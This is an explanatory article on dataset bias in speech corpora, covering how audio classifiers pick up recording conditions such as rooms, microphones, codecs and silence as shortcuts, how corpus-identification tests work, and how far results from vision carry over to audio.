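# Dataset bias in speech corpora: how audio classifiers learn recording conditions, and how invariance to the dataset is tested

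## What does it mean for a speech dataset to be biased?

In speech research, dataset bias is an accidental link between how recordings sound and their labels. A speech dataset, or corpus, is a set of recordings that one team collected under one protocol, usually with each recording labelled, for example as coming from a speaker with Parkinson's disease, as angry, or as synthetic. Corpora differ in microphone, room, file format and speakers. If one of these differences happens to correlate with the label, an audio classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to label new recordings) can score well by detecting that difference while learning little about disease, anger or synthesis. In *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026) use "dataset bias" for this problem and distinguish it from unfair treatment of demographic groups.

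Suppose a hospital team wants to detect a neurological disease from the voice, and records fifty patients in a clinic room and fifty healthy volunteers in a university office. The clinic has a ventilation fan and the office does not, so a classifier can label all hundred recordings correctly by detecting the fan. Testing it on more recordings collected the same way won't reveal the problem, because the fan still separates patients from volunteers. When the hospital then uses the classifier in the clinic, where the fan is in every recording, it reports the disease in everyone.

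The example is invented, but Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, call recording controls in a different room from patients "a rather common scenario" in medical datasets. Programs can also tell recording sites apart easily. UCLASS, an archive of recordings of people who stutter, contains some recordings from a clinic and some from University College London. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, trained classifiers to predict the site and reached an F1 score of up to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. The best result came from the parts of the recordings without speech. UCLASS has no healthy speakers, so the classifiers could not have been separating patients from healthy controls. In the Pitt corpus, which has both, classifiers have detected Alzheimer's disease nearly perfectly from silence alone.

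Sometimes the healthy group has the better recordings. In *Comparator Loss* (2025), users of a voice-banking service recorded themselves remotely, in whatever room they had, while a supplementary group of healthy volunteers recorded under more controlled conditions. The paper therefore treats comparisons with the healthy group as suspect. It considers comparisons between users whose condition already affects their speech and users whose condition does not yet more reliable, since both groups recorded through the same service.

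### From the mouth to the file

*Schrödinger Bridge for Generative Speech Enhancement* (2024) gives the usual model of what a single microphone captures:

y = h * x + n

Here x is the clean speech, n is noise, and h is the impulse response, roughly what the microphone would pick up if the speaker produced one sharp click. The star stands for convolution, which makes each instant of the recording a sum of the speech at that instant and at earlier ones, weighted by h. A wall that returns an echo after 20 milliseconds appears in h as a spike at 20 milliseconds. Everything in the formula except x belongs to the channel, which is whatever alters the sound between the speaker's mouth and the stored file.

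The filter h has at least two parts. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Audio Splicing Detection and Localization Using Environmental Signature*, write it as a room filter convolved with a microphone filter, and find that the room filter is the stronger of the two when the microphone is good. Forensic analysts rely on the room filter. *EnvId* (2024) starts from the observation that reflections leave a trace of reverberation, which analysts can use to try to infer where a recording was made.

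The phone used for recording matters a good deal too. For *POLIPHONE*, Salvi, Leonzio and colleagues (2024) played the same material through a loudspeaker to 20 smartphones in an echo-free room and trained a classifier to identify the phone. At a sampling rate of 44.1 kHz, it was almost always right on voices absent from the training data, even though the team had evened out differences in level and dynamic range. Two of the phones cut everything above 8 kHz, and another set the signal to zero whenever nobody spoke. At 16 kHz, which keeps only frequencies below 8 kHz, the best accuracy was 92%. Many speech classifiers work at 16 kHz, so they lose part of this cue, but evidently not most of it.

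The formula is a simplification. *Helsinki Speech Challenge 2024* (2024) lists effects that a filter plus noise cannot produce, such as saturation, where equipment flattens the loudest peaks, and harmonic distortion, where it adds overtones absent from the original speech. A recording also usually goes through further steps before anyone trains on it.

One step is level adjustment. *Towards General Discrete Speech Codec for Complex Acoustic Environments* (2025) makes level explicit in a longer version of the formula, which in the present notation reads

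y = 10^(l/20) · (h * x + 10^(−μ/20) · n)

with l the gain and μ the signal-to-noise ratio (how far the speech stands above the noise), both in decibels. The gain sits outside the bracket. Turning a file up or down therefore removes loudness as a cue but leaves the ratio of speech to noise exactly where it was. Loudness is worth removing all the same: in TORGO, a corpus of dysarthria (slurred or effortful speech after neurological damage), Jouaiti and Ma found that loudness features contributed most to the classifier's decisions. Dysarthria does affect loudness, but so do the recording gain and the distance to the microphone.

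Coding, the compression of audio into formats such as MP3, discards parts of the spectrum. *Efficient Audio Enhancement with a Differentiable Psychoacoustic Loss* (2026) reports that an MP3 encoder at 32 kilobits per second removes everything above 5.5 kHz and leaves gaps in the spectrum below that. Milder coding behaves more like added noise. *AnyRIR* (2025) estimated a room's impulse response from music and found the error about 15 dB higher when the played and captured signals had gone through MP3 at different bitrates. Dataset creators can at least process every class the same way. In *EchoFake* (2025), a corpus of genuine, fake and replayed speech, all recordings go through the same loudness adjustment and 64-kilobit MP3 compression, so neither step separates the classes.

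Trimming changes how much silence a file has and where. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) compared the genuine recordings from the 2019 and 2021 editions of ASVspoof, a series of public challenges for spoofing detectors, which separate genuine speech from synthetic, converted or replayed speech. They found that the length of the opening silence had changed drastically because the 2021 organisers had trimmed the recordings to the speech.

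A finished file has an echo pattern, a frequency response with an upper limit, background noise with a particular level and spectrum, a loudness, and some silence at either end. It may also have clipped peaks and gaps in the spectrum left by a codec. Corpora also differ in their speakers, language and speaking task, which are not part of the channel.

### Kinds of dataset shift

A classifier learns from one distribution of recordings and works on another. Write P(x, y) for the joint distribution of inputs and labels, where x now means the whole recording as the classifier receives it and y its label. There are two ways to factorise it:

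P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Dataset shift means that P(x, y) differs between training and use, and the factors show where the difference lies.

- **Shift in the inputs.** P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Between 2019 and 2021 the ASVspoof organisers kept the synthesis systems and sent the speech through telephone and internet-call codecs. A fake was still a fake, but it sounded different.
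- **Shift in prevalence.** P(y), the share of positive cases, changes. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A Corpus-Only AUC Diagnostic for Pooled Speech-Based Depression Detection*, combined five depression corpora in which between 11% and 52% of speakers count as depressed.
- **Shift in the relation of label to input.** P(y | x) changes. The same five corpora define depression by a score of 10 on one questionnaire, by 53 on another, or by a clinician's diagnosis. One person saying one sentence could be a positive case in one corpus and a negative case in the next.

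In the clinic example, the relation between label and input changes, which is worse than a shift in the inputs alone. In the training data, every recording with a fan came from a patient, so P(patient | fan) was 1. In the clinic, if one visitor in ten is ill, it is 0.1. The disease and its effect on the voice are the same, but the probability changed because the healthy speakers moved rooms and the patients did not. Sahidullah and colleagues therefore describe mismatch through P(x | y), separately for each class, which makes such a one-sided change visible.

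A shortcut is a cue, like the fan, that predicts the label in the dataset but is not part of the task. Shortcuts also occur outside medicine. *SEAM* (2026) detects scripted answers in job interviews. Its scripted speech comes mostly from readings of books and encyclopedia articles, and its spontaneous speech comes from podcasts and other sources. Its designers worked to stop it from relying on the heuristic that "clean audio implies scripted speech." *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (Amiri, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "noise disparity" for the special case in which the distribution of n depends on the class.

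Rubio and colleagues formally define shortcut dependency for spoofing detectors. They separate the traces that synthesis leaves in a signal from the side effects of a particular production pipeline, such as unnatural pauses. A detector has a shortcut dependency if the side effects correlate with the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation also varies with them among recordings whose synthesis traces are the same. Ordinary input shift hurts almost any detector and does not mean that it learned the wrong thing. A shortcut fails when its link to the label breaks, even if the acoustics are otherwise benign. Both worsen the score on new data, so the drop alone does not show which occurred.

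### How audio classifiers work and how researchers score them

Most systems have two stages. The first turns a recording into a list of numbers and the second predicts the label from the list.

In the older approach, engineers choose which features to compute. The program cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and computes the features for each frame. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, for example, compactly describe the shape of the spectrum. Dey, Sahidullah and Saha (2022), in *An Overview of Indian Spoken Language Recognition from Machine Learning Perspective*, point out that the speech signal carries speaker identity, emotion, channel characteristics and background noise along with the language, and a spectrum measures all of these at once. Clinical studies often use ready-made feature sets. Jouaiti and Ma used eGeMAPS, which has 88 features, and ComParE, which has 6,373.

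Newer systems start from a pretrained encoder, a large neural network that has already learned general regularities of speech from many hours of unlabeled audio. Common encoders are wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and the multilingual XLS-R. The encoder outputs numbers for each short stretch of sound, and averaging them over the recording gives an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole recording. Researchers then add a small classifier. Polak and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and fit a logistic regression; Amiri and colleagues add two linear layers to wav2vec 2.0; Rubio and colleagues put a larger network on XLS-R and in some versions retrain the encoder as well. Researchers also train simple classifiers or regressions, called probes, on embeddings to find out what information they contain, such as the noise level instead of the diagnosis.

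Three metrics recur in this literature. The AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is chance. The equal error rate (EER), commonly used in spoofing detection, is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine speech rejected. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). Weighted F1 is the average of these scores across classes, weighted by class size.

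Weighted F1 is easy to misread because it has no fixed chance level. In the extended version of the depression corpus DAIC-WOZ that Jouaiti and Ma used, 209 of 275 participants are not depressed. A program that always answers "not depressed" would get a weighted F1 of about 0.66 on that mix. Jouaiti and Ma also obtained 0.66 from full interviews with the ComParE features, so unless their test speakers had a quite different mix, that classifier had learned almost nothing, not even a shortcut. Ferrer and colleagues recommend always reporting the score of such a naive system. They also object to AUC and EER for systems that must give a yes or no, because neither metric tests a threshold that the developer fixed in advance.

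None of the three can expose a shortcut if the test recordings come from the same collection as the training recordings. The sound of the fan is in both, so a classifier that relies on it scores higher. In *A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets*, Gauder, Riera and colleagues (2026) warn that scores on health data can be overestimated in this way.

### Recognisable, predictive, used

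People often confuse three claims about dataset bias: that a program can recognise which corpus a recording comes from, that the corpus predicts the label, and that a trained model uses cues to the corpus to predict the label. Each can be true without the next, and each needs its own test.

Polak and colleagues tested whether corpora are recognisable by training a probe to name the source of each of 590 speakers from their five corpora. The probe was right 97.5% to 99.8% of the time, whereas always naming the largest corpus would be right 27.5% of the time. Language must account for some of this accuracy, since only one of the five corpora is in English and only one is in Italian. The result does not yet show that recognising the corpus helps to predict depression. If exactly a quarter of the speakers in every corpus were depressed, knowing a speaker's corpus would not help anyone guess whether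 that speaker was depressed.

Counting the labels in each corpus is enough to show whether the corpus predicts the label, without any audio. Polak and colleagues report a "corpus-only AUC" of 0.697 for corpora with prevalences from 11% to 52%. The training pool in *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) is close to the extreme. Two of its six corpora contain only real speech and two contain only fake speech, so the corpus name alone determines the label for those four.

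Polak and colleagues note that their figure shows only that corpus membership carries information about the label, and that how much a classifier exploits this information depends on the representation and the training. Measuring a given model's reliance on the cue requires changing the cue and observing the predictions. Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for Alzheimer's detection in *Beyond Decodability*. A linear probe could predict a recording's noise level quite well from HuBERT's embeddings, but they treat this only as evidence that the embeddings contain the information. To test whether it influences the diagnosis, they added noise and reverberation and counted how often the predicted diagnosis flipped.

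Amiri and colleagues biased a dataset of clean emotional speech by giving each of four emotions its own background noise: a kitchen, a park, a meeting or a cafeteria. With the speech 10 dB above the noise, a classifier trained on these recordings scored 94.4% on test recordings with the same pairing and 28.2% on clean ones, where guessing gives 25%. A classifier of the same design, trained and tested on clean speech, scored 59.3%. Part of the drop on clean speech may be because the first classifier hadn't been trained on recordings without noise. But that can't explain why it scored above 59.3% on the noisy recordings. Kitchen noise doesn't make anger easier to hear, so the extra correct answers came from the pairing.

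The same applies within a single corpus, with "room" or "microphone" in place of "corpus". *Evaluating pretrained speech embedding systems for dysarthria detection across heterogenous datasets* (2025) notes systematic differences in recording conditions between the healthy and impaired speakers in TORGO and in UASpeech, another dysarthria corpus. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, reports that broadcast corpora more often have women in formal, scripted settings and men in spontaneous conversation, which ties signal quality to gender. Counting labels per room is easy if someone documented the rooms, but often no one did. For the Swedish Parkinson's recordings in *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026), the device is documented but the location, surroundings and noise level are not, so anyone who wants to know whether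 these correlate with the diagnosis has to work it out from the audio.

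## Can a model tell which dataset a recording comes from?

Researchers usually answer this by training a classifier on exactly that question. They pool recordings from K corpora, discard the original labels and label each recording with the corpus it came from. They then train a classifier on part of the pool and have it name the source of the recordings they held back. The score is the share it gets right:

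accuracy = P(g(x) = D)

Here g(x) is the corpus the classifier predicts for recording x, and D is the true corpus. If every corpus contributes the same number of recordings, random guessing among the K corpora gives an accuracy of 1/K. Otherwise, the fair baseline is a program that always predicts the largest corpus.

Clinical corpora are small, so chance also affects the measured accuracy. If a program guesses at random between two equally large corpora, its accuracy on n held-out speakers has a standard deviation of √(0.25/n). For 50 speakers that is 7 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% would be weak evidence that a program can tell the corpora apart. Here n is the number of speakers rather than clips, because a classifier tends to be right or wrong about all the clips of one person in one room.

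The test comes from computer vision. Torralba and Efros presented it in 2011 as "Name That Dataset", in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 collections, trained simple classifiers to identify which collection an image came from, and tested them on new images. The best classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. Some of this accuracy was expected, because some collections had more city scenes and others more countryside. So they repeated the test using only the cars, cropped from images in five collections, and a classifier still named the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars also differed between collections, since one showed them mostly from the side and another had many racing cars.

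Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on three collections of web images that were supposed to be large and varied enough to avoid the problem. Their network was right on 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty people with a background in machine learning, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

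Liu and He also drew three pretend datasets at random from a single collection. With up to 10,000 images in each, a network could memorise which dataset each training image came from, but it did no better than guessing on held-out images. A similar check for speech is to divide a corpus's speakers at random into two pretend corpora. If a classifier can tell these apart on held-out recordings, it is probably recognising individual speakers who appear in both training and test.

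### Infant cries from two hospitals

Onu, Sheetha and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Domain-Invariant Classifiers for Infant Cry Sounds*, applied the test to clinical audio. They want to detect neurological injury in newborns from their cries, and they have recordings from hospitals in Brazil, Canada and Nigeria, with labels based on doctors' examinations. This study uses two of the hospitals. The source hospital, with 406 patients, supplies the labelled training data, and the detector must then work at the target hospital, with 1,507 patients. Newborns suit the test well because they neither speak a language nor read passages aloud, which removes two of the usual differences between speech corpora.

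A small neural network accurately identified which hospital a recording came from. An injury detector trained at the source hospital did worse at the target hospital than one trained on the target hospital's own recordings. Both detectors were tested on the target hospital's babies, so the gap can't be due to one having harder patients. But the second detector may have had more training data, since the target hospital had nearly four times as many patients.

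To find out where the difference came from, Onu and colleagues looked at pitch, one of the most important features of a cry. They extracted the cries from the recordings, ran a pitch tracker on them and plotted a histogram for each hospital. The two histograms largely overlapped, so the team concluded that the babies sound alike and that the bias comes from something else, such as background noise or room acoustics.

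That is a reasonable guess, but pitch is only one property of a cry. Cries could also differ in length, hoarseness or the pauses between them, or staff at one hospital might tend to start recording when a baby is more upset. Checking whether a classifier can identify the hospital from only the audio between cries would test the explanation more directly.

The study does contain an indirect test, because one of its remedies assumes that the explanation is right. During training, the team mixed noise from the target hospital into cries from the source hospital:

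s′ = s + αn

Here s is the cry recording, n is a stretch of noise from the target hospital, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. If the hospitals differ mainly in background noise, a detector trained this way should recover much of the performance it loses at the target hospital. The team compared this method with five that use unlabelled cries from the target hospital. The table gives the mean AUC over five training runs and its standard error, where an AUC of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

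| Method | What it does | AUC at source | AUC at target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Trains on source cries only | 80.0 ± 1.9 | 72.3 ± 0.9 |
| Target noise injection | Adds the target hospital's noise to source cries | 84.1 ± 0.2 | 72.9 ± 2.0 |
| Entropy minimisation | Makes the detector more confident on target cries | 76.0 ± 3.3 | 72.9 ± 1.8 |
| Unsupervised batch normalisation | Recomputes the network's normalisation statistics on target cries | 77.2 ± 1.9 | 73.0 ± 0.9 |
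| HAFN | Pulls the average length of the embeddings at both hospitals towards one fixed value | 85.5 ± 1.9 | 74.0 ± 1.9 |
| SAFN | Lengthens the embeddings step by step | 86.7 ± 1.1 | 75.9 ± 1.3 |
| SymNets | Trains the network to make the hospitals indistinguishable while keeping injured and healthy apart | 83.5 ± 0.7 | 77.5 ± 2.1 |

Noise injection gained 0.6 points at the target hospital. The standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points, so there is no detectable effect. SymNets gained 5.2 points, a bit over twice the standard error. The paper reports this gain as 7.2%, relative to the starting value of 72.3. The standard errors cover only the variation between training runs, and a different draw of test patients would add more variation.

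Noise injection did better at the source hospital, where it gained 4.1 points even though the target hospital's noise never occurs there. It seems to have worked as general data augmentation. This counts against background noise as the main cause of the gap, but it doesn't rule out the rest of the channel. In the formula y = h * x + n, the method changes only n, while the room and the microphone are in h. Noise injection also can't remove the source hospital's own noise, which is already in the recordings. Onu and colleagues point out that target AUC was still rising as they collected more noise, so the method may have had too little noise to draw on.

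The success of SymNets doesn't identify the cause either, because the method suppresses whatever distinguishes the hospitals. A model can tell the hospitals apart, and the detector generalises poorly from one to another, but it's unclear which property of the recordings is responsible, or whether the same property explains both findings.

### Devices and rooms in embeddings

The hospital network was trained to tell hospitals apart, but an encoder trained for another purpose can also retain information about the dataset. Liu and He showed this in vision. They took an encoder trained without labels on other images and trained only a linear classifier on its output, which identified the collection an image came from 76.2% of the time. Many speech classifiers also start from an encoder trained for another purpose, and its output may still carry information about the microphone and the room.

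Speaker embeddings are a good place to look for the same effect in audio. A network learns them by telling speakers apart, a task in which the recording device is a nuisance. In *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?*, first published in 2017, Wang, Qian and Yu (2025) tested whether three older kinds of speaker embedding contain information about the device. They used RSR2015, a corpus of short English sentences read by 300 people and recorded on six phones and tablets. All three kinds predicted the device with accuracy well above the 16.7% expected from guessing.

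The baseline here may need to be higher than random guessing, however. *On Residual CNN in text-dependent speaker verification task* (2017) reports that everyone was recorded in an office, each on three of the six devices, chosen at random. A probe that recognises the speaker can therefore rule out half the devices and be right a third of the time without detecting any trace of the device. Unless the probe is trained and tested on different speakers, its accuracy should be compared with 33%. *Disentangled speaker and nuisance attribute embedding for robust speaker verification* (2020) reports that two of the six devices are the same model of Samsung phone, which makes part of the task hard.

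Studies that try to identify the recording session have the same problem. In *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors*, Raj, Snyder and colleagues (2019) used a probe to identify which of 828 sessions, from 62 speakers, a recording came from. It was correct about 45% of the time, and most of its errors were confusions with other sessions from the same speaker. Recognising the speaker and then guessing among their sessions would be correct only about 7% of the time, so the embeddings contain more than the voice, but the extra information could be the words. The data also includes four versions of each recording, the original and three with added music, speech or noise. If versions of one recording were in both the training and test sets, the probe could succeed by recognising the utterance.

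Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-related Tasks*, reported a higher accuracy, 86.21%, for identifying which of 232 recorded conversations an embedding came from. But different conversations mostly involve different people, so this result is even weaker evidence about the channel. Accuracy stayed below 40% when they probed the same kinds of embedding for which of eleven types of scene, such as drama or vlog, the recording came from.

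A cleaner test keeps the sound the same and changes only the channel. This is possible with POLIPHONE, a dataset in which 20 phones recorded the same material in an echo-free room. Salvi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the phone from recordings of environmental sounds, then tested it on environmental sounds, speech, noisy speech and music. Its average accuracy was over 86%, compared with 5% for guessing. The classifier can't be relying on voices or words, because its training recordings contained no speech.

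They also trained classifiers on clean audio passed through each phone's measured impulse response, the part of h that belongs to the microphone. These classifiers were on average 9% less accurate on the real recordings than classifiers trained on real recordings. So most of what identifies a phone is its filter, and the rest presumably comes from things like the phone's own noise.

In *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection*, Ewert, Putze and colleagues (2026) used the same impulse responses to make 20 extra versions of each recording in a German corpus of healthy and disordered voices. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the originals to detect voice disorders, then compared its embeddings of the versions. In a two-dimensional projection, the versions of a single utterance were widely spread and overlapped with those of other speakers.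 Such projections distort distances, so the detector's scores are better evidence. Its average recall over the two classes was 84.0% on the originals, a mean of 81.3% across the phones, and 71.5% on the worst phone, a Moto G9 Power.

Most phones therefore reduced the detector's performance only a little, and one reduced it a lot. Ewert and colleagues suspect that this phone weakens sound between 500 and 2,000 Hz, but Salvi and colleagues, who measured the impulse responses, list it among the phones with an almost flat response. It is also the phone that sets the signal to zero when it detects no speech. This may have interfered with the test tone, so the measured response may not represent how the phone treats a voice.

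Embeddings also contain information about the room. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, studied CLAP, a model that matches sounds with text descriptions. They took studio recordings of 110 English speakers and added simulated reverberation that took between 0 and 2 seconds to die away. They restored each file to its original level so that loudness couldn't be used as a cue. The test speakers were not in the training data. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the embedding, predicted the reverberation time to within 0.12 seconds on average and explained 92% of its variance.

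Loudness was equally easy to predict in a separate experiment. Martel and colleagues found similar results in eight other audio models, except that some architectures ignore amplitude by design and so lose loudness completely. The encoders did not need to learn anything about datasets to capture these properties. If two corpora differ in room or loudness, a classifier built on such embeddings can usually use that difference from the start.

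### Controls for a corpus classifier

Two real corpora rarely differ only in the channel. Polak and colleagues' probe identified which of five depression corpora a recording came from almost without error, even at matched level. They list language, speaking task, recording conditions, recruitment and labelling protocol as possible reasons, and say that five corpora are too few to separate them. To find out how much the channel contributes, researchers have to rule out the other explanations one at a time.

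The first thing to control is speaker identity. Very few people take part in two corpora, so a classifier can identify the corpus by recognising the speaker. A speaker-disjoint split, in which no speaker appears in both training and test, prevents this. Onu and colleagues split their cry recordings by patient for the same reason. All versions of a recording should also stay on the same side of the split. Even then, the corpora may contain different kinds of speakers. If one contains pensioners and the other students, a classifier can still assign an unfamiliar old voice to the first, and only matching the speakers for age and sex helps.

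Level and bandwidth are the easiest properties to match. Researchers can scale every file to the same loudness and remove all frequencies that any of the corpora lacks. A telephone recording sampled at 8 kHz contains nothing above 4 kHz, and the upper half of its spectrum stays empty after conversion to 16 kHz, so the other corpora need to lose everything above 4 kHz too. In the POLIPHONE experiments, most smartphones could still be identified from audio sampled at 16 kHz, so such matching may achieve little.

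Comparing corpora in the same language controls for language but often for little else. Three of Polak and colleagues' corpora are in Mandarin. In one, people answered prompts; in another, young people read aloud and introduced themselves; and in the third, elderly people gave interviews. A probe could tell these three apart by age or speaking task. Ideally, the same people would do the same task under both protocols, but this is expensive.

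Another option is to remove the speech and test whether a classifier can identify the corpus from the non-speech segments alone. Jouaiti and Ma's classifier could identify the recording site in UCLASS this way. These segments contain no words and hardly any voice, though breathing and the length of the pauses may remain as cues.

The controls are easier to interpret when they lower the score than when they don't. If matching the bandwidth reduces accuracy from 99% to 80%, the classifier was relying partly on bandwidth. If accuracy stays at 99%, bandwidth alone may still be enough to identify the corpora, because the classifier can use other cues once bandwidth is matched. Training a second classifier on only the suspected cue, such as the average spectrum of each file, would show whether that cue is enough.

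### Resolution artefacts in vision, and their counterpart in audio

Vision researchers now dispute what the dataset-classification test measures. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, start from Liu and He's finding that a network with 7,000 parameters beat people by 27 points, which shouldn't happen if the task requires understanding pictures. Liu and He had added noise, blur and colour changes to all the images to check whether their networks were using traces of image compression or colour processing. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, which they took as evidence that the networks were using more than such low-level traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou think they overlooked image size. The collections differ in typical resolution, and resizing every image to 224 × 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on the original size.

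They tested this by giving three trained dataset classifiers 1,000 computer-generated textures that depict nothing. At 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in the collection DataComp, the classifiers attributed 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp. At 640 × 640 pixels, a size common in CC, another collection, they attributed 49% to 57% to CC. It's hard to see what besides size could have caused this. In another experiment, they shrank all images to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged them, and accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%. This is weaker evidence, because shrinking an image also destroys detail.

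Saleknia and Sabokrou propose grouping images without using the dataset labels, as an alternative to the test. They sorted the images into three clusters using features from DINOv2, an encoder trained to give similar outputs for differently cropped and coloured versions of an image. The clusters matched the three collections for 47% of images, where chance is 33%. They conclude that the collections differ much less in content than Liu and He's 84.7% accuracy suggests.

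Resolution clearly matters, but 47% may understate the difference in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou applied the same clustering to original images and artificially sharpened, enlarged copies. It separated them no better than chance, while a linear probe on the same features was right 77% of the time. They count this in favour of clustering, since the copies show the same things as the originals. But it also means that clustering can miss a difference present in the features, so it could miss a modest difference in content too.

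This objection is much weaker for speech. Vision researchers wanted to know whether collections show different parts of the world, and image size got in the way. Researchers concerned with recording conditions want to detect the audio equivalents of image size, such as the original sampling rate, the gaps left by a codec and the noise floor. If a classifier recognises a corpus because somebody once converted it from 8 to 16 kHz, the test has worked. In audio, the result is misleading when the score comes from language or subject matter but the researcher attributes it to recording conditions. Clustering in a space that reflects content would make this problem worse.

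Two of Saleknia and Sabokrou's points do carry over to speech. They describe a "Whac-a-Mole" problem, in which researchers suppress one artefact and the classifier then relies on another. Matching level and bandwidth will therefore seldom reduce a corpus classifier's accuracy to chance, and the remaining accuracy is not necessarily due to language or speakers. They also note that a classifier trained on dataset labels can use any difference between the datasets, however slight, so an accuracy of 99% may come from a difference that no one can hear and that a disease classifier would never learn.

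The experiment with meaningless textures would be easy to repeat in audio. Researchers could generate plain noise, match it to each corpus in bandwidth, level and file format, and run it through a classifier trained on the real recordings. If the classifier assigns the noise to the matching corpus, it can identify a corpus from those properties alone, without cues from the speaker, language or room.

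## When does a recognisable dataset become a shortcut?

Recognising the corpus improves a classifier's predictions only if the label is more common in some corpora than in others. In that case, predicting the label from the corpus reduces the loss in ordinary training, often by more than predicting it from the speech does.

### Two cues for one label

Suppose half the speakers in a training set are ill, and a classifier can use two cues, each indicating "ill" or "healthy". The channel cue, say a hum from the clinic's equipment, agrees with the label in 90% of cases. The speech cue, say a slight tremor in the voice, agrees in 75%. The two cues are independent given the label, so tremor is equally common among ill speakers with and without the hum.

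By Bayes' rule, each cue then shifts the log-odds of illness by an amount that depends on its reliability:

log-odds(ill) = ± ln(0.9/0.1) ± ln(0.75/0.25) = ± ln 9 ± ln 3

A cue's sign is plus when it points to "ill". Since ln 9 is twice ln 3, the channel cue counts twice as much as the tremor. The two cues conflict in 30% of training cases. In those cases the best prediction follows the channel, which is right three times out of four. A classifier with these weights is right in 90% of training cases, the same as if it ignored the tremor.

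At a new hospital where the hum is equally common among ill and healthy people, the classifier still follows the hum whenever it conflicts with the tremor. Its accuracy falls to 50% and its AUC falls from 0.945 to 0.625, whereas the tremor alone would give an accuracy of 75% and an AUC of 0.75. The AUC stays above chance because the classifier did learn the tremor, which still affects the ranking among people whose recordings match on the hum. But it gives the tremor too little weight for the new hospital.

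No other predictor does better on the training distribution, so more recordings from the same clinic would only estimate the same weights more precisely. Better speech cues would help. Three independent cues, each as good as the tremor, would have a combined weight of ln 27 and outweigh the channel whenever all three agreed.

### The preference for simple cues

Neural networks can follow the less reliable of two cues because it is easier to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call a cue's reliability "predictivity" and its ease of extraction "availability". They generated data with a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that matched it less often, and amplified the shortcut to make it more available. They then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. When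 the shortcut was 64 times stronger than the core feature and matched the label 85% of the time, the networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did, and this excess was larger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it.

The preference can be extreme. For *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), researchers joined a handwritten digit to a photograph so that each half of the image predicted the label. The networks relied only on the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone could reach 95.4% accuracy. However, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that in a similar test, changing the activation function, the nonlinear step inside the network, could shift the preference towards either half. The preference isn't always harmful, either. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and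 colleagues argue that a bias towards simple functions helps explain why large networks generalise at all.

These experiments used images or artificial data. In speech, channel cues are probably highly available, because a microphone's filter affects every frame of a recording, while a symptom such as an unusual pause occurs only occasionally. Martel and colleagues could also predict reverberation time from an embedding with only a linear probe.

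The closest test in audio concerns sounds such as coughing rather than properties of speech. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) tested how well classifiers recognise a class of sound from one or five examples. They mixed each sound with a background 8 dB quieter, then tested the classifiers either with the same pairing of sounds and backgrounds or with backgrounds that could also occur with other classes. With five examples per class, a simple classifier on the pretrained encoder CLAP fell from 95.3% to 87.0% when the pairing changed. Part of that drop may come from backgrounds that point to the wrong class. Large encoders therefore don't solve the problem by themselves, but the classification method used with them matters. A method that also used the similarities among the test recordings lost only 1.5 to 2.6 points across four encoders.

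The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The expected length, in bits, is

total cost = L(p) + N · E[−log₂ p(y | x)]

where L(p) is the length of the description of predictor p, and N is the number of training examples. A complicated predictor costs more at the start but less per example, so it wins only once N is large enough.

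In the example of the hum and the tremor, suppose the speech cue takes 100 bits to describe. On its own, it saves 0.19 bits per recording, so it makes up for those 100 bits after about 530 recordings. If the classifier already uses the channel cue, the speech cue saves only another 0.07 bits per recording and needs about 1,430 recordings. The 100 bits is an invented figure, but for any description length, the channel cue nearly triples the data needed before the speech cue is worth learning, and many clinical corpora have only a few hundred speakers.

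More data can also lead a network to use a shortcut. Marty and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with two added cues, an easily learned colour and a harder set of watermarks that revealed the image's source. In one set-up, more data moved the networks from colour to the shape of the digit. In another, it moved them from shape to the watermarks. Across configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The speech equivalent of the second set-up would be a classifier that has enough data to identify a recording's corpus and then bases its prediction on that corpus's share of positive labels.

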